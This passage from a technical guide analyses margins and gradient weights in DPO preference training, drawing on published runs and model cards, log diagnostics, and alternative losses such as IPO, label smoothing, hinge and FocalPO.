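The same comparison can expose a mislabelled metric. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, the documentation of another training library, lists a loss of 0.6838 and a margin of 0.0021. With the standard loss, an average margin of 0.0021 can't produce a mean loss below 0.6921. The log's average chosen and rejected rewards, 0.0536 and 0.0322, differ by 0.0215, which fits the logged loss. The logged margin is exactly a tenth of that difference, as it would be if the code had multiplied by a $\beta$ of 0.1 one time too many. Checking the margin against the rewards and the loss is therefore useful when comparing runs from different libraries.

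### Margins from a separate reward model

Papers on preference data often report margins that don't depend on the policy. Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, distinguishes an explicit reward margin from an implicit one. The explicit margin is the difference between the scores that a separately trained reward model gives the two responses. The implicit margin comes from the policy and the reference model, and is the gap $h$, without $\beta$.

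Ideally, the DPO margin $m$ ends up equal to the explicit margin, but the two can differ widely before and during training. If a reward model scores two responses 6 points apart, their explicit margin stays at 6 throughout the run, but their DPO margin starts at zero. A histogram of explicit margins shows how clear-cut a dataset's preferences are according to the reward model, but not which pairs have large gradient weights.

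Huang and colleagues combine the two kinds of margin to select training data. They score each pair by the size of its explicit margin minus the size of its current implicit margin, so a high score means that the preference is clear but the policy has yet to learn it. Before ordinary DPO training, all the implicit margins are zero and the score would reduce to the size of the explicit margin, so they use SimPO's implicit reward throughout the paper.

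The implicit margin of −5.5 in their example of a mislabelled pair is therefore a SimPO gap. In an ordinary DPO run, the same pair's margin would start at zero and reach −5.5 only if training on other pairs pushed it there.

The scales may also differ. Huang and colleagues note as a limitation that their method needs a tuned $\beta$ to make explicit and implicit margins comparable. A reward model's score difference of 3 therefore shouldn't be put into $\sigma(-m)$ as if it were a DPO margin.

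### How far the mean weight fell in eight runs

Mouiche and Bahi report the most direct published measurements of the gradient coefficient. They propose Gate-DPO, a variant that weakens the push on rejected responses that are already very improbable, and use standard DPO as a baseline. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained four models on each of two datasets, Anthropic-HH dialogues and UltraFeedback. The runs used $\beta = 0.1$, a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and batches of four pairs, and lasted five to six epochs.

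At each checkpoint, they calculated $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for every held-out pair and averaged the results. Since $\beta$ is constant within a run, the mean weight falls by the same percentage as this average. They report the "decay" over the first 4,500 training examples but give no formula for it. The table is based on the assumption that "decay" means the share lost from the starting coefficient of 0.05, and it also lists the mean weight that would remain.

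| Model | Fall on Anthropic-HH | Mean weight left | Fall on UltraFeedback | Mean weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 0.283 | 63.0% | 0.185 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 0.266 | 67.6% | 0.162 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 0.419 | 21.2% | 0.394 |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 0.482 | 5.0% | 0.475 |

The main experiments used 5,001 training pairs, so 4,500 examples are less than one epoch. The held-out weights should therefore be close to the weights that new training pairs had when they were used in an update. Even in the run with the largest fall, almost a third of the starting weight remained, which is the weight of a single pair with a gap of about 16 nats. These runs don't support the idea that DPO's gradient nearly disappears during the first pass through the data.

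The amount of fading varied between models even at the same $\beta$ and learning rate. The mean weight fell much further in the two small models than in the two with 7 billion parameters. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the fall in Qwen1.5-7B was over four times that in LLaMA-7B. Four models from different families are also too few to separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and earlier training.

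The weight fell further on UltraFeedback than on Anthropic-HH for every model, by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. This could be because UltraFeedback's responses are longer, so small changes at each token add up to a larger margin, or because its preferences are easier to learn. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The gradient weight may stay high simply because training has barely changed the model. For LLaMA-7B on Anthropic-HH, Mouiche and Bahi report that the log-probability fell by an average of 0.06 nats for chosen responses and 0.88 for rejected ones. The average gap was 0.82 nats, or a margin of 0.08. The gradient weight was still almost at its full value because the model had learned very little about the order of the held-out pairs.

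For three of the models, the published log-probabilities on Anthropic-HH make it possible to compare the measured fall with the fall that would result if every pair had the average margin.

| Model | Average gap | Fall at the average margin | Measured fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 14.45 nats | 62% | 43.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.21 nats | 21% | 16.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.82 nats | 4.1% | 3.7% |

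The calculation from the average gap overstates the fall in all three cases, most of all where the gap is widest. Variation in the gap from pair to pair would produce this pattern. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since the average gaps describe the trained models and the measured falls cover only the first 4,500 examples.

The individual percentages also deserve some caution. The paper reports baseline changes of both −11.90 and −4.84 nats in the chosen response's log-probability under standard DPO, with the same model (Pythia-410M), dataset and training budget. If repeated runs can differ that much, a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

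### Four runs on UltraFeedback

Developers often publish their final evaluation averages on a model card, the page that describes a released model. A well-known early example is Zephyr-7B-beta, a 2023 chat model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The Hugging Face page for a compressed copy, *zephyr 7b beta 5.0bpw exl2*, reproduces the original model's evaluation results.

Three other runs used a processed version of the same dataset. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* used QLoRA, a form of LoRA for compressed models, at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The other two runs updated all the model's parameters. Both are named *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*, but the first is described on Hugging Face's card and the second on a separate card. The last column gives the limits on the mean weight that follow from each run's accuracy and loss.

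| Run | Average margin | Accuracy | Mean loss | Weight at the average margin | Limits on the mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 3.80 | 78.1% | 0.750 | 0.022 | 0.11 to 0.53 |
| zephyr-7b-dpo-full, first | 0.96 | 76.6% | 0.502 | 0.276 | 0.12 to 0.39 |
| zephyr-7b-dpo-full, second | 0.82 | 77.0% | 0.526 | 0.306 | 0.12 to 0.41 |
| zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora | 0.66 | 74.2% | 0.547 | 0.340 | 0.13 to 0.42 |

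At the end of training, Zephyr-7B-beta's average weight on held-out pairs was at least 22 percent of its starting value, because the model ranked more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order and each of those had a weight of at least one half, the starting value. Calculating the weight from the average margin instead gives about 4 percent.

Its loss of 0.750 is also higher than the 0.693 of an untrained model, even though it ordered 78 percent of the pairs correctly. Some of the misordered pairs must therefore have had margins well below zero. The correctly ordered pairs had an average margin of at least 4.9, since the negative margins of the misordered pairs lowered the overall average. If the misordered pairs accounted for all of the loss, their average loss would be 3.4, which is the loss of a pair at a margin of about −3.4. Their actual average loss was somewhat lower, because the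 correctly ordered pairs also contributed.

Held-out results like these are of little use for judging the late stages of training. *Zephyr*, the 2023 paper that introduced the model, reports perfect accuracy on the training set after one epoch of DPO. Every training pair was then in the right order and so had a weight below one half, while more than a fifth of the held-out pairs had weights above it. The paper calls this strong overfitting but reports the surprising finding that it did not harm the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

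### A smaller margin from a wider gap

The log-probabilities on the model cards suggest that the QLoRA run's probabilities had moved further from the reference model's than Zephyr-7B-beta's had, even though Zephyr-7B-beta's margin is almost six times as large.

Hugging Face lists average log-probabilities for Zephyr-7B-beta of −299.5 nats for the chosen responses and −340.2 for the rejected ones, a difference of 40.7 nats under the policy. The difference was 68.1 nats in the QLoRA run and 82.0 in the second full run. The average gap $h$ is this difference minus the same difference under the reference model. If the reference models had similar differences, $h$ was about 27 nats larger in the QLoRA run than in Zephyr-7B-beta, and about 41 nats larger in the second full run.

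That assumption is plausible because the reference models were all Zephyr models after supervised fine-tuning and the evaluation pairs came from UltraFeedback. A wider gap can produce a smaller margin only if $\beta$ is smaller, and we can estimate how much smaller from the cards' figures.

Suppose Zephyr-7B-beta used $\beta = 0.1$, the low end of the range that Hugging Face called typical in an older edition of its manual. Its average gap was then 38.0 nats, and its reference model's lead was $40.7 - 38.0 = 2.7$ nats. With the same reference lead, the other two runs had gaps of 65.3 and 79.2 nats. Dividing their margins by these gaps gives

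$$\beta \approx \frac{0.664}{65.3} = 0.0102 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta \approx \frac{0.820}{79.2} = 0.0103$$

Both runs therefore probably used $\beta = 0.01$. The exact value depends on the assumptions, but the order of the gaps holds as long as the reference leads were similar.

The average margin alone would have ranked these runs in reverse order of how far the two responses' probabilities had moved apart. It still ranks them correctly by the weight at the average, which depends on $m$.

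### Other reasons why runs differ

The eight runs by Mouiche and Bahi used the same $\beta$, yet the average gap on Anthropic-HH ranged from under 1 nat to more than 14 across the three models compared above. The model and the data affect the gap even when the training settings don't change.

The learning rate also matters, and suitable values depend on the method. Hugging Face recommends about $10^{-5}$ for training small added matrices, higher than is usual for updating all the weights. The QLoRA run used half the recommended rate, which was still ten times the rate Mouiche and Bahi used.

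Repeated passes widen the gaps especially on training pairs. Xu and colleagues reported an average gap of 1,540 nats after about 16 passes through 500 pairs, whereas Mouiche and Bahi measured their coefficients on held-out pairs during the first pass. Even with the same model and $\beta$, those two measurements would give very different margins.

A published average margin is therefore a poor target for a new run. Margins from two runs are comparable only if the runs use the same $\beta$ and evaluation pairs, and both report training margins or both report held-out margins. Checkpoints within a single run meet these conditions if the developer measures the same training and held-out samples at each one.

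## Checking what a large or a negative margin means

Even within a single run, very different changes in the model can produce the same margin. At $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.4 is a gap of 14 nats and gives a gradient weight of 0.2. The weight is the same whether the chosen response gained 7 nats and the rejected one lost 7, or the chosen response lost 12 and the rejected one lost 26.

### When the chosen response loses probability too

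The DPO loss can fall while both responses lose log-probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Mouiche and Bahi measured this in their standard DPO run with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The table gives the average change in log-probability relative to the reference model.

| Response | Change |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 nats |
| Rejected | −26.35 nats |
| Unrelated responses | −27.55 nats |
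| The model's most probable output | +5.85 nats |

A fall of 11.90 nats makes a chosen response about 150,000 times less probable, even though the gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45 nats, which looks like successful training. Spread over 200 tokens, the fall lowers each token's probability by only 6 percent, so it is easy to miss in per-token figures.

The probability of unrelated responses fell even more than that of the rejected ones, although no pair directly lowered it. Probabilities must sum to one, so what these responses lost went to outputs that were already likely under the model. Mouiche and Bahi call this squeezing, a term from earlier work by Ren and Sutherland.

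A pair's own update can lower the probability of its chosen response. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To first order, one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big]$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big]$$

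The chosen response loses probability if the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. For example, if $\|g_w\|^2$ is 1, $\|g_l\|^2$ is 2 and the inner product is 1.2, the first bracket is −0.2 and the second is −0.8, so both responses become less probable while the gap widens by 0.6 units. Xu and colleagues give the same condition for when the margin stops tracking the chosen response's probability. They also found a correlation of only about 0.13 between margin and accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition.

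Both equations contain the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, so the push on both responses weakens as the margin grows. At a gap of 14.45 nats, a pair has 38 percent of its starting weight. If the rejected response then lost another 15 nats while the chosen one stayed the same, the weight would fall to a tenth of its starting value. The chosen response would still be almost 12 nats below where it began, and training on that pair would do little to raise it. Where the inner product is large, however, the smaller weight at least slows the chosen response's decline.

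A smaller gap is also not enough to tell how training changed the model's probabilities. In the same experiments, IPO and Gate-DPO (Mouiche and Bahi's own variant) both reached a gap of 8.48 nats. With IPO, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 0.95 nats and that of unrelated responses fell by 7.82. With Gate-DPO, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.17 nats and that of unrelated responses fell by only 1.42.

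DPO often fails to promote chosen responses effectively, but not always. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) cites seven earlier papers on this failure. In Mouiche and Bahi's standard DPO runs, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 6.24 nats with Qwen1.5-7B on Anthropic-HH but rose by 1.13 nats with LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback.

A fall in the chosen response's probability is not always harmful, because that response is only one of many good answers to the prompt. Mouiche and Bahi report that AI judges preferred the gated models in all 32 of their comparisons, with win rates between 52.0 and 68.7 percent. This suggests that avoiding the fall has some benefit, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts.

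The sign to look for in a training log is that `rewards/chosen` is negative and falling while `rewards/margins` rises. For the Pythia run, the averages would appear as about −1.19 for `rewards/chosen` and 1.45 for `rewards/margins`. Dividing `rewards/chosen` by $\beta$ gives the change in log-probability from the reference model, in nats. A developer can then score a fixed set of good answers from outside the training pairs under both the policy and the reference model. If those answers are losing probability as fast as the rejected responses, the model is concentrating its probability on a few outputs.

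### When the policy still prefers the rejected response

A positive margin shows that the policy favors the chosen response over the rejected one more than the reference model does, but the policy may still give the rejected one the higher probability. In 2024, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the chosen response the higher probability. They found accuracies below 60 percent for a range of preference-trained models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and a Zephyr model trained with DPO.

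On AlpacaFarm, a dataset with the share of judges who preferred each response, the Zephyr model ranked 42 percent of pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54 percent by average log-probability per token. Length therefore accounts for some of the errors. The calculated accuracy of perfect training on the same pairs, taken as the median over a range of $\beta$ values, was 99 percent for total log-probability and 98 percent for the average.

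"Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings" reports DPO runs on Anthropic-HH with GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama 2 7B, using three random seeds for each, to see how rankings change in training. The analysis followed 1,000 training pairs in a Pythia run. When the validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. The training loss had kept falling mainly because margins grew on pairs that were already ranked correctly.

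They also proved how low the loss on a pair must get before its ranking changes. If the reference model favours the rejected response by $d$ nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$\text{loss} \le -\log \sigma(\beta d)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this threshold is 0.313 for an error of 10 nats and 0.018 for an error of 40 nats. Chen and colleagues conclude that DPO is poorly suited to correcting even mild errors. Fading weights are unlikely to fully explain this, since a pair with an error of 10 nats still has over half its starting weight when its ranking changes. The policy may not have moved far enough by the time the validation loss stops improving.

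These figures describe models from 2023 and early 2024 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. More recent "accuracy" figures often measure something else. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines preference accuracy using ratios to the reference model, and sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares implicit rewards to calculate `dpo_pair_accuracy`.

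*AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating video advertisements, reports both measures in one table. Accuracy at choosing an advertising strategy rises from 49.72 percent before DPO to 56.48 percent after. The first figure is based on comparing the model's own likelihoods and the second on comparing implicit rewards, so we can't tell from the increase whether the model's own rankings improved.

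A developer can measure ranking accuracy from the log-probabilities already saved for the margin calculation:

```python
right = pi_w > pi_l             # policy ranks the pair correctly
ref_right = ref_w > ref_l       # reference model did so too

print("ranking accuracy:", ref_right.mean(), "->", right.mean())
print("errors corrected:", right[~ref_right].mean())
print("errors introduced:", (~right[ref_right]).mean())
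print("chosen less probable than before:", (pi_w < ref_w).mean())
```

Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens in the response and rerunning the code shows how much length affects the result. If `rewards/accuracies` is high but ranking accuracy has changed little, the model has learned the direction of the preferences but reversed few of its original rankings.

Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during a Pythia-2.8B training run, using GPT-4 to judge the win rate on 500 responses. Both measures rose early in the run. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving. A developer who wants better responses should therefore check the responses as well as the rankings.

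### How a few pairs come to dominate the gradient

Pairs with negative margins have weights above one half, and their share of the total weight grows as other pairs saturate. For example, if five of 100 training pairs stay at a margin of −2 while the other 95 gain margin together, those five make up a growing share of the total weight.

| Margin of the 95 pairs | Mean weight of all 100 | Share of total weight on the five |
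|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.30 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.089 | 49% |
| 5 | 0.050 | 87% |

The five pairs keep the same weight, 0.88, throughout. AdamW can strengthen the effect by enlarging the updates these pairs produce. Their share of the gradient also depends on the magnitudes and directions of the response gradients.

Xu and colleagues call this gradient concentration, and warn that interference from the hard pairs can then shrink the margins of pairs the model has already learned. To test this, they multiplied the rejected response's log-ratio by a constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, where $\gamma = 1$ is standard DPO. In their theory, a larger $\gamma$ makes the gradient concentrate sooner.

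On 50 tracked hard examples from a mathematics dataset, average accuracy was 91 percent at $\gamma = 0.25$, 97 percent at 0.5 and 87 percent at 0.75. Standard DPO's accuracy ranged from 82 to 98 percent across three seeds. With Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 98 to 88 to 83 percent as $\gamma$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75 to 1. On easier arithmetic problems, accuracy was 100 percent for every positive $\gamma$.

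The results fit the theory but are only weak evidence for it. Standard DPO's scores varied more between seeds than the average scores did between values of $\gamma$. Changing $\gamma$ also changes the direction of each update, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of concentration.

### Hard, mislabelled or beyond the model

A pair's margin can stay negative because the model needs more training to learn the pair, because the label is wrong, or because the model can't capture the difference between the responses. The weight depends on the margin regardless of the cause, so a mislabelled pair can push the model towards the worse response with almost the maximum weight.

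The most direct check is to have the pairs judged again. A developer could take the 100 training pairs with the lowest margins and 100 random ones, shuffle them, and give them to judges who can't see the original labels. If the judges reverse 40 labels in the first group and 10 in the second, wrong or ambiguous labels explain many of the negative margins. If they reverse a similar number in each group, the low-margin pairs are more likely to be hard.

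The developer can test whether the model can learn these pairs by training a copy on them alone. If their margins rise, the model can fit them, and it probably failed to earlier because other pairs interfered or training was too short. Rising margins don't show that the labels are right, because the model may be memorizing wrong ones. If the margins stay negative despite a reasonable learning rate and enough steps, the model or the small set of weights being trained may lack the capacity to fit the pairs.

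The last explanation is less likely for large models. The Zephyr run's perfect training accuracy, for example, shows that a model with 7 billion parameters could raise the margin of every training pair above zero in one epoch.

Negative pairs are also worth checking for truncation at the length limit. If truncation removes the part that made the chosen response better, the label may no longer fit the remaining text.

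Contradictory labels on similar pairs can also hold a margin at a moderate positive value, as the calculation with flipped labels showed.

### Should misordered pairs have the most weight?

Rafailov and colleagues' evidence for DPO's weighting is the failure of unlikelihood training, which gave pairs the same weight even after the model had learned them. That failure better supports reducing the weight of learned pairs than giving the most weight to misordered ones.

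Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FocalPO* that DPO overemphasizes misordered pairs. They cite Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO rarely corrects wrong rankings even though its gradient emphasizes them. But Chen and colleagues measured rankings by the policy's own probabilities, whereas DPO's weight depends on the margin, so the finding doesn't show that DPO fails on the pairs it weights most.

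The proposal can still be judged on its results. With $p = \sigma(m)$, the predicted probability of the judge's choice, FocalPO changes the loss from $-\log p$ to $-p^{\gamma}\log p$. Here $\gamma$ is a new constant, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.05. Differentiating gives the weight

$$\sigma(-m)\;\sigma(m)^{\gamma}\,\big[1 + \gamma \log \sigma(m)\big]$$

Liu and colleagues also tried the opposite emphasis, with the loss $-(1-p)\log p$. The table compares the three weights.

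| Margin $m$ | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.998 | 0.517 | 1.010 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.708 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.423 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.0006 |

FocalPO never gives a pair more weight than DPO does. It leaves the weight of well-ordered pairs almost unchanged and reduces the weight of misordered ones, so well-ordered pairs gain weight only relative to misordered ones. Its weight is highest at a margin of about −2.25, where the model gives the judge's choice a probability of only 10 percent. A pair at −2 has six times the weight of a pair at 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the change when they describe FocalPO as prioritizing correctly ranked pairs.

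They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a Mistral 7B model and compared their responses with those of GPT-4 models on two benchmarks.

| Model and benchmark | DPO | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 48.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 33.1% | 34.6% |
| Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.6% | 22.5% |
| Mistral, Arena-Hard | 16.4% | 17.1% |

FocalPO won all four comparisons, but only the first difference is large. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and Arena-Hard has 500, so a score near the middle of the range has a standard error of about two points. FocalPO did worse than DPO on one test of grade-school math, where the Llama model scored 72.6 percent with FocalPO and 75.4 percent with DPO.

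The opposite emphasis performed worse than DPO. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence against focusing on misordered pairs, but the opposite emphasis raises the weight at a margin of −2 by only 13 percent, while it cuts the weight at 2 by 77 percent. It may have performed worse because it cuts the weights of correctly ordered pairs too soon. A fairer test would change the weights of misordered pairs by equal amounts in each direction and leave the other weights unchanged.

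In *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked which pairs moved a model towards its eventual behaviour. They trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and collected the finished model's answers to a separate set of questions. Every 1,000 training steps, they calculated whether the DPO gradient at that point would make those answers more probable. They repeated the calculation for the third of pairs with the highest weights, the middle third and the lowest third.

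Pairs with higher weights did not consistently contribute more. Wang and colleagues conclude that the weight is an unreliable reward signal and serves mainly to discount learned pairs, which limits overfitting. (In one passage they associate small weights with small margins, which reverses the formula, but their main explanation has it the right way round.)

Their measure is based on the model's final answers, which may not be the answers people prefer. They found that parts of the loss that work against those final answers can still improve performance. When they removed the part that acts on rejected responses during the first 3,000 steps, or the part that acts on chosen responses after step 6,000, results got worse or training became unstable. In their main experiments, they removed data by weight only for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that weights individual tokens rather than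 preference pairs. The results therefore don't show how much worse DPO would perform without its most heavily weighted pairs.

The three studies support reducing the weight of learned pairs more strongly than they support giving the worst errors the maximum weight. Whether the maximum weight helps probably depends on the data. If most pairs with negative margins are correctly labelled and learnable, a high weight focuses training on the pairs the model still needs to learn, but if many are mislabelled, it amplifies the labelling errors. Flipping a known share of labels and comparing DPO with FocalPO on clean held-out pairs would test this. For a particular run, re-judging the pairs with the most negative margins is a better guide to whether to change the weighting than either paper's benchmark scores.

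### From symptom to check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| `rewards/margins` rises while `rewards/chosen` falls below zero | Both responses are losing probability, the rejected one faster | Convert the rewards to nats and score unrelated good answers under both models |
| `rewards/accuracies` is high but ranking accuracy has barely changed | The gaps are smaller than the reference model's errors, or length dominates the ranking | Count corrected and newly introduced errors, with and without dividing by length |
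| Some training pairs stay negative while the rest saturate | Hard pairs, wrong labels, truncation or too little capacity | Judge the pairs again alongside a random sample, inspect the truncated texts, then train a copy on the negative pairs alone |
| Learned pairs lose margin late in training | Updates from other pairs conflict with them | Follow the same pairs across checkpoints and compare their gradients with those of the most heavily weighted pairs |

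## Choosing a different beta or a different weighting

A developer can change how DPO weights preference pairs by changing a setting, the loss or the data. Each option replaces the coefficient $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ with another one, which widens the gap between the two responses if it is positive and narrows it if it is negative. In recent comparisons, losses that only bound the margin have seldom clearly beaten plain DPO, so it makes sense to identify a specific problem in the run before switching.

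### Changing beta, stopping earlier or refreshing the reference

The easiest change is to choose a new value of $\beta$, which determines how wide a pair's gap becomes before its influence fades. The weight falls to a tenth of its starting value at a gap of $2.94/\beta$ nats, so a developer who wants pairs to keep at least a tenth of their starting weight up to a gap of 60 nats needs a $\beta$ of about 0.05.

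Response length affects the choice of $\beta$. If responses grow from 200 to 1,000 tokens, the same shift per token produces a gap five times as wide. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 would make learning on a pair fade at the same shift per token as before.

The best $\beta$ also depends on how clear-cut the preferences are. *ξ-DPO* cites win rates from the paper that introduced β-DPO, a method that adjusts $\beta$ during training. On pairs with a small reward gap, the win rate fell from 43 to 37 to 33 percent as $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.5. On pairs with a large reward gap, it rose from 7 to 28 to 31 percent. A model can easily separate clear-cut pairs, so a small $\beta$ may let it move too far from the reference model before the weights fade.

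A reasonable search starts with $\beta$ at 0.1 and tries a larger value for clear-cut pairs or a smaller one for subtle differences and long responses. The comparison should be based on the quality of the trained models' responses, because margins at different values of $\beta$ aren't comparable. Each value requires its own training run, and a single $\beta$ still has to suit every pair.

Stopping earlier requires no extra training if the run saves checkpoints, and it leaves the coefficient at $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for every step taken. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy peaked at gaps of roughly 10 to 30 nats and then declined. At $\beta = 0.1$, these gaps correspond to margins of 1 to 3, over which a pair's weight falls from 54 to 9.5 percent of its starting value. This range isn't a general stopping rule, since Zephyr-7B-beta reached perfect training accuracy without apparent harm to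 its conversational score. Stopping also ends training on the hard pairs, which still have large weights.

A developer can instead copy the current policy into the reference model during training, which resets every margin to zero and every weight to one half. Xu and colleagues tried this with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Its best accuracy was 50 percent with a frozen reference, 68 percent when they refreshed the reference every 2,000 steps, and 73 percent when they refreshed it every 200 steps. However, each refresh weakens the tie to the original model, because it lets the policy move away from a new starting point.

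### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains on each pair as if a small share $\varepsilon$ of its verdicts went the other way:

$$\text{loss} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The coefficient is the one that flipped labels produce:

$$\beta\,\big(\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\big)$$

The margin therefore settles at the same value, $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the coefficient is negative for pairs with a margin above 2.94, so further training shrinks their margin.

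Smoothing adds only one term to the loss and prevents a pair's own gradient from widening its gap forever. It does much less to limit the influence of wrong labels. At a margin of −3, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ lowers the coefficient from 0.095 to 0.090, so a mislabelled pair that the model ranks against its label keeps almost all its influence. Correctly labelled pairs near the resting point lose nearly all their influence, which raises the mislabelled pair's share of the total.

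### A target margin

A target margin $\delta$ inside the sigmoid gives the loss $-\log\sigma(m-\delta)$ and the coefficient

$$\beta\,\sigma(\delta - m)$$

This shifts the weight curve to the right by $\delta$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each pair keeps a given weight for another 10 nats. The coefficient is positive at every margin, so the margin's growth slows later but doesn't end. A pair trained on its own would reach a margin of 10 about 2.7 times as fast as under plain DPO.

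A target margin helps when pairs lose their weight before the model has learned enough from them, but it can also make training push the gap far too wide. In *ξ-DPO*, a Pythia-2.8B model trained with SimPO on low-gap pairs had a win rate of 49.5 percent with a target of 1 and 3.2 percent with a target of 6. SimPO measures gaps per token, and these runs used $\beta = 2$, so a target of 6 required a gap of 3 nats per token, a factor of 20 in average token probability. On high-gap pairs with $\beta = 10$, the win rate was 30.2 percent with a target of 1 and 31.5 percent with a target of 6.

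The reference model already sets a different target for each pair. Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, separates its influence from that of the policy by giving each its own constant:

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a_\theta - \gamma\,a_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $a_\theta$ is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected one's under the policy, and $a_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same difference under the reference model. Ordinary DPO has $\gamma = \beta$. With $\gamma = 0$, the weight depends only on $a_\theta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that the starting model ranks wrongly by 40 nats begins with a weight of 0.98, instead of 0.5 as in ordinary DPO, and its weight stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly.

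This suits a developer who cares about ranking accuracy, but the loss no longer ties the policy to the reference model. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, SimPO, which also drops the reference, diverged 82 times as far from the starting model as DPO did.

### A hinge

A hinge loss, $\max(0, c - m)$, has a coefficient of $\beta$ when the margin is below the threshold $c$ and zero above it. Its advantage is that a pair stops contributing once its margin passes $c$. Below $c$, however, the coefficient doesn't shrink as the margin grows. With $c = 4$, a pair at a margin of 3 has 21 times the coefficient it would have under DPO, and a mislabelled pair that never reaches the threshold keeps the full coefficient. Updates from other pairs can still widen a pair's margin beyond the threshold, and the hinge loss does not narrow it again.

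The threshold $c$ has to be positive. Cho analyses a hinge loss with $c = 0$ and points out that it is already zero when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so almost nothing is learned. Cho also says the original DPO loss would be close to zero at that point, but it is actually 0.693, and every pair has a weight of one half.

### IPO's fixed target

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the sigmoid with a squared distance to a target gap of $1/(2\tau)$ nats, where $\tau$ is a positive constant. In the scaling that Xu and colleagues use, the loss is $(\tau h - \tfrac12)^2$ and the coefficient is

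$$\tau - 2\tau^2 h$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the coefficient is 0.1 at the start, zero at a gap of 5 nats and negative beyond that.

Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to address a problem DPO has when preferences are nearly deterministic. In Rho's summary of their argument, if every annotator in a finite sample prefers the same response, the observed preference implies an infinite difference in reward. DPO then keeps widening the reward gap, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy near the reference. IPO's target stays finite even when the annotators agree completely.

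Xu and colleagues measured gaps of 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9 nats, roughly in line with the predicted targets of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5. Flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels lowers the predicted target only to $(1-2\varepsilon)/(2\tau)$, so flipping 10 percent of them would lower a target of 5 nats to 4.

IPO has two drawbacks. It gives every pair the same target, however clear the preference, and its coefficient has no upper limit for misordered pairs. At a gap of −30 nats and $\tau = 0.1$, the coefficient is 0.7, while DPO's can't exceed 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$. A badly misordered pair with a wrong label can therefore do more damage under IPO than under DPO. Xu and colleagues also tested a Huber loss, whose coefficient is linear near the target, like IPO's, but capped further away.

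### Adjusting the weight for each batch or pair

β-DPO sets a new $\beta$ for each batch from the batch's average gap $\bar h$. As Rho gives the rule,

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\,\big[1 + k(\bar h - h_0)\big]$$

where $h_0$ is a threshold and $k$ a constant between 0 and 1. The coefficient becomes $\beta_{\text{batch}}\,\sigma(-\beta_{\text{batch}}h)$. Batches with wide gaps get a larger $\beta$, so their well-separated pairs fade sooner. The method needs no second model, but it gives clear and subtle pairs in the same batch the same value.

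Rho also warns that $\beta_{\text{batch}}$ can become negative. With $k = 0.5$ and $h_0 = 3$, for example, it is negative for any average gap below 1 nat, including the zero gap at the start of training. A negative $\beta$ reverses the update and trains the model towards the rejected responses.

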